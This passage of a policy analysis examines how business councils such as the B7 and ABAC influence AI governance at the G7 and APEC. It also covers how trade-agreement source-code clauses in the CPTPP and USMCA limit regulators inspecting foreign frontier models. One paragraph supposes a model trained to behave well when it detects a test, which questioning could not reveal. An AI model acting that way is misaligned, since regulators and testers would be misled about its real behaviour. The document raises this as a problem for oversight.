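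| A common framework for AI skills | Support for AI literacy, and a G7 training hub | Absent |
| Plans for using AI in public services, with shared procurement practices | A role for procurement guidelines recognised | Absent |
| A network of AI mentors for companies | Absent | Absent |
| A standard way to measure AI's environmental impact | Voluntary sharing of knowledge on measurement | Absent |

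The leaders did not take up any of these requests in their main text on the economy. The only paragraph on AI in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) deals with frontier models and the financial system, a subject the B7's AI recommendations hardly touch. The leaders did want technology companies to join the finance ministers' discussions, which gave business another way to take part.

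The dates weaken the B7's apparent success in the ministers' column. The ministers announced the readiness tool for small firms twelve days before the B7 asked for one, and G7 governments had published a blueprint on AI adoption by small firms the previous December (G7, 2025). The federations may have influenced this work earlier. The ministers thanked the B7 for its contribution, but they also thanked the Tech 7, Youth 7, Labour 7 and Think Tank 7, so the thanks are poor evidence of any group's influence.

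Companies asked for more on the environment than governments would accept. The B7, which includes the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for shared and transparent methods to measure AI's environmental impact. The American government resisted, and CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that the final text covered that impact only in terms of energy consumption.

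The B7's experience with export controls shows how little business groups can do when a government has decided to act. The B7 asked G7 countries to consult one another on export controls, coordinate their licensing and limit the effects on allies' supply chains. Two days later, without consulting allies, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models.

### How much a match proves

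When a business's request appears in a government text, the request may have changed the text, or the government may already have wanted the same thing. The match is stronger evidence of influence if the government was unlikely to include the point without the request.

Suppose that a request always gets into the text when business has influenced it. If governments would have mentioned training workers with a probability of 0.9 without any company asking, finding it in the text multiplies the odds of business influence by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which barely changes them. If governments would have included a more unusual request on their own with a probability of 0.05, finding it multiplies the odds by 1/0.05, or 20.

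By this standard, the paperless trade centre is good evidence that ABAC can influence APEC, because ministers were unlikely to propose an ABAC-led centre on their own. The matches on AI skills and small firms are weak evidence. A better test would be ABAC's July 2026 request that APEC add a specific "Collective Action" on AI to its long-term plan, the Aotearoa Plan of Action, which was under review.

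Comparing texts also misses influence that leaves no written record. If a company persuades a government never to propose a rule, there is no request or draft to compare. The method also detects more of the influence exerted through official channels, because requests made there are published.

### What studies of AI lobbying found

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, analysed the responses that companies, campaign groups and others sent to public consultations on European AI rules. All types of respondents were concerned about AI and supported some regulation, but businesses were less worried about AI's drawbacks and preferred laxer rules. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

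That design measures what organisations want by asking many respondents the same questions. It does not show which of them got what they wanted. The pattern by country suggests that views will be more sharply divided in a forum dominated by countries with strong AI industries than in one where most members only buy the technology.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that overemphasises some goals. Fifteen experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 named advocacy, and 10 named influence over academic research.

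Seventeen interviews can show which mechanisms informed people consider plausible, but not how often they work. The experts may also have been describing the same few well-known episodes. Still, their most common answer fits the gap in the tracing method, because a company that has shaped the agenda before a meeting does not need to win an argument there.

### The source-code clause

Companies have won protection in trade agreements, which are legally binding, unlike the texts of APEC or the G7. Several agreements stop governments from demanding source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of selling software in their countries. A competitor who obtains the code can copy a product or find its weak points.

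Two of the most important examples are the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which links economies including Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, and the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA). Under the basic rule in both, a government may not require the transfer of source code, or access to it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by someone from another member country.

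| | CPTPP, Article 14.17 | USMCA, Article 19.16 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Source code | Source code and algorithms expressed in it |
| Software covered | Mass-market software, excluding software for critical infrastructure | No such limit |
| Exception for regulators | May require changes to code so that it complies with the law | May demand code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
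| Other exceptions | Commercial contracts, patent disputes | Protection against unauthorised disclosure required when regulators use the exception |

Both agreements also contain general exceptions, such as those for measures necessary to protect life and health, and exceptions for essential security interests. Their digital chapters do not apply to government procurement, so an army or ministry can insist on seeing the code of software it buys.

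Software companies and their trade associations, mainly American ones, had pressed for this protection. They reasonably feared that source code given to a regulator could reach a local competitor. Around the end of 2014, China drew up rules that would have required suppliers of computer equipment to its banks to hand over source code. It suspended the rules after foreign companies and governments protested.

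In the terms of the first section, this is a restraint problem. Each government would gain by seeing foreign companies' source code while other governments left its own companies' code alone. Trade agreements handle this well because a law that demands source code is public, so other members will almost certainly notice it. A member that breaks the rule can face a formal dispute and lose trade benefits. Economic institutions can therefore hold governments to a promise of restraint when cheating is visible and a penalty is already in place.

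The promise is a problem for frontier AI because it restrains regulators. Suppose Canada wanted to know whether an American developer had trained its model to behave well when it detects a test. Questioning the model might not reveal this, since the model would be behaving well at the time, but the code used to train it might. Under the USMCA, Canada could ask for the code in a specific inspection of that model, but it could not require every American developer to hand over its code before selling a model in Canada.

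The CPTPP is less clear because it has no equivalent exception for inspections. A Japanese regulator who wanted a British developer's code might argue that the model was not mass-market software, or that seeing the code was necessary to protect people's lives. If it made the second argument, Japan would have to defend it before a trade panel, and the UK would answer that testing the finished model was enough.

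The clause limits AI oversight less than it might seem to. A government can still test a model through its ordinary interface, as the AI institutes do, or require a safety report. Much of what a frontier model can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and neither agreement specifies whether weights count as source code. The clause protects only foreign owners, so the American government can still demand code from American developers, and the limit falls mostly on countries that import their frontier models.

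The EU's AI Act shows what access to source code a regulator might want. Authorities can get the source code of a high-risk system if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other checks have proved insufficient. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can request access through technical means that include source code. The EU belongs to neither the CPTPP nor the USMCA, but members of those agreements would have to check whether a similar law fitted within the exceptions.

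### Washington changes its mind, twice

In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for such a rule in the WTO's negotiations on electronic commerce. It also stopped supporting rules to protect free data flows and prohibit forced local storage of data. The office of the US Trade Representative said that many countries, including the United States, were reconsidering their approach to data and source code and needed room to set policy. Congress was debating privacy, competition and AI at the time, and the administration did not want a trade treaty to settle these questions first.

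Business groups protested, as did some members of Congress from both parties, who argued that Washington was abandoning US companies to foreign demands. Unions, consumer groups and critics of large technology companies welcomed the change. The WTO text that negotiators published in July 2024 has no source-code clause, and the United States did not join it.

The second Trump administration has returned to the older position in bilateral deals. Its October 2025 trade agreement with Malaysia bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to provide source code as a condition for doing business. The CPTPP and USMCA clauses have stayed in place. The three North American governments were due to review the USMCA in July 2026, but even without an extension it runs until 2036, far longer than any AI declaration has lasted.

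Official business channels have not made the clause a priority recently. ABAC's 2025 report contains model provisions for digital trade agreements under seven headings, including AI, cybersecurity, data flows and paperless trade, but none covers source code. ABAC had consulted more than 250 business participants, 142 of them by survey, who complained mainly about compliance costs, restrictions on data and inconsistent rules. In 2026 it asked members to consider joining the WTO's e-commerce agreement and the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, neither of which has the clause.

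The source-code clause may still spread through requests that do not mention it. ABAC wants members to expand the region's existing trade agreements, including the CPTPP, as steps towards a wider free trade area. The B7 also wants closer cooperation with the CPTPP. A government that joins the CPTPP accepts the clause along with the tariff cuts, and few ministers will refuse a trade agreement over one article on software.

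### What companies bring

Governments can't easily govern frontier AI without companies' help. Developers know how they trained a model and where it fails, and the AI institutes have been able to test unreleased models largely because developers agreed to provide them. Companies also have to carry out most of what governments decide. If they can't understand a questionnaire, their answers will be useless, as some answers to the first version of the Hiroshima reporting framework were.

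These arguments support working with the companies that build frontier models, but they give much less support for working through the official business channels. Most members of ABAC and the B7 federations use AI rather than build frontier models. They can tell ministers why a factory or bank has not adopted AI, which was the purpose of ABAC's study of fourteen deployments, but they cannot tell them whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen.

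Governments can also get knowledge without inviting companies to a summit, by requiring developers to disclose it, hiring their own specialists or paying independent testers. This takes longer and costs more, and staff at the leading companies may still know things that no outsider thought to ask about. But a regulator that depends entirely on voluntary access risks losing it after an unwelcome finding.

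Companies' promises need the same tests that the first section applied to governments. In their declaration on sustainable AI infrastructure, ABAC's members promised more investment, efficient cooling and a preference for suppliers who use resources responsibly. They did not set amounts or dates, or agree to report on what their own companies had done. An investor who already planned to build a data centre can keep most of that promise without changing those plans.

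### What the channels leave out

The main complaint about business involvement is that it narrows the agenda to adoption. Documents from the B7 and ABAC support this complaint. Most of the B7's eight recommendations on AI adoption are about getting companies and governments to use more AI, and none includes testing for dangerous capabilities before release. ABAC's letter to the digital ministers has four headings: AI adoption, infrastructure, quantum technology and digital trade.

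Companies in these bodies ask for protection against some technological dangers. ABAC's 2026 statement on quantum technology warns that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break widely used encryption. The statement calls for new encryption and says companies may have to start switching as early as 2029. Banks and logistics firms would be among the victims, so they have a direct reason to want governments to prepare. The worst harms from a frontier model would fall mostly on people outside the company that sold or used it, so a business council has less reason to raise them.

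Defenders can answer that adoption is a proper subject for an economic forum, and that governments chose it too. The evidence from APEC partly supports them. ABAC wanted more on regulation than the leaders adopted, and it named AI when the leaders avoided the word. Many members' ministers would want skills and data centres on the agenda even if no company had asked. Business influence therefore can't fully explain what is missing, though a council with different members might have pressed for something else.

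The contrast with trade law strengthens the objection to voluntary terms. ABAC prefers voluntary standards and proportionate, risk-based rules for AI, but for digital trade it wants constraints on governments, namely a permanent ban on tariffs on digital products and a rule against requiring computing facilities to be kept in a particular country. The business community can coherently reply that tariffs and data rules are well understood, while a binding AI rule written in 2026 could be obsolete by 2028. The source-code clause does not fit that reply very well, because it was written before anyone had released a chatbot like ChatGPT and now limits how governments may inspect systems that the negotiators did not have in mind.

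Unions and campaigners have fewer ways to take part than business does, especially at APEC. *Cooperation in a brutal world* (2026), from T7, the think tank group that advises the G7, warns that AI is creating new forms of dependence on a small number of players. The B7 treats this subject more gently. It recommends mapping dependencies and diversifying suppliers, but it also represents some of those suppliers' customers and partners. APEC's leaders' meeting has no comparable second source of advice built into it.

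Adding seats for unions would help less than it seems to. At the OECD, unions had equal standing with business and still lost on testing. At the G7, ministers thanked every group in the same sentence. If APEC created a union council and its leaders appointed the members, as they do for ABAC, some of the 21 governments choosing them would be ones that do not allow independent unions.
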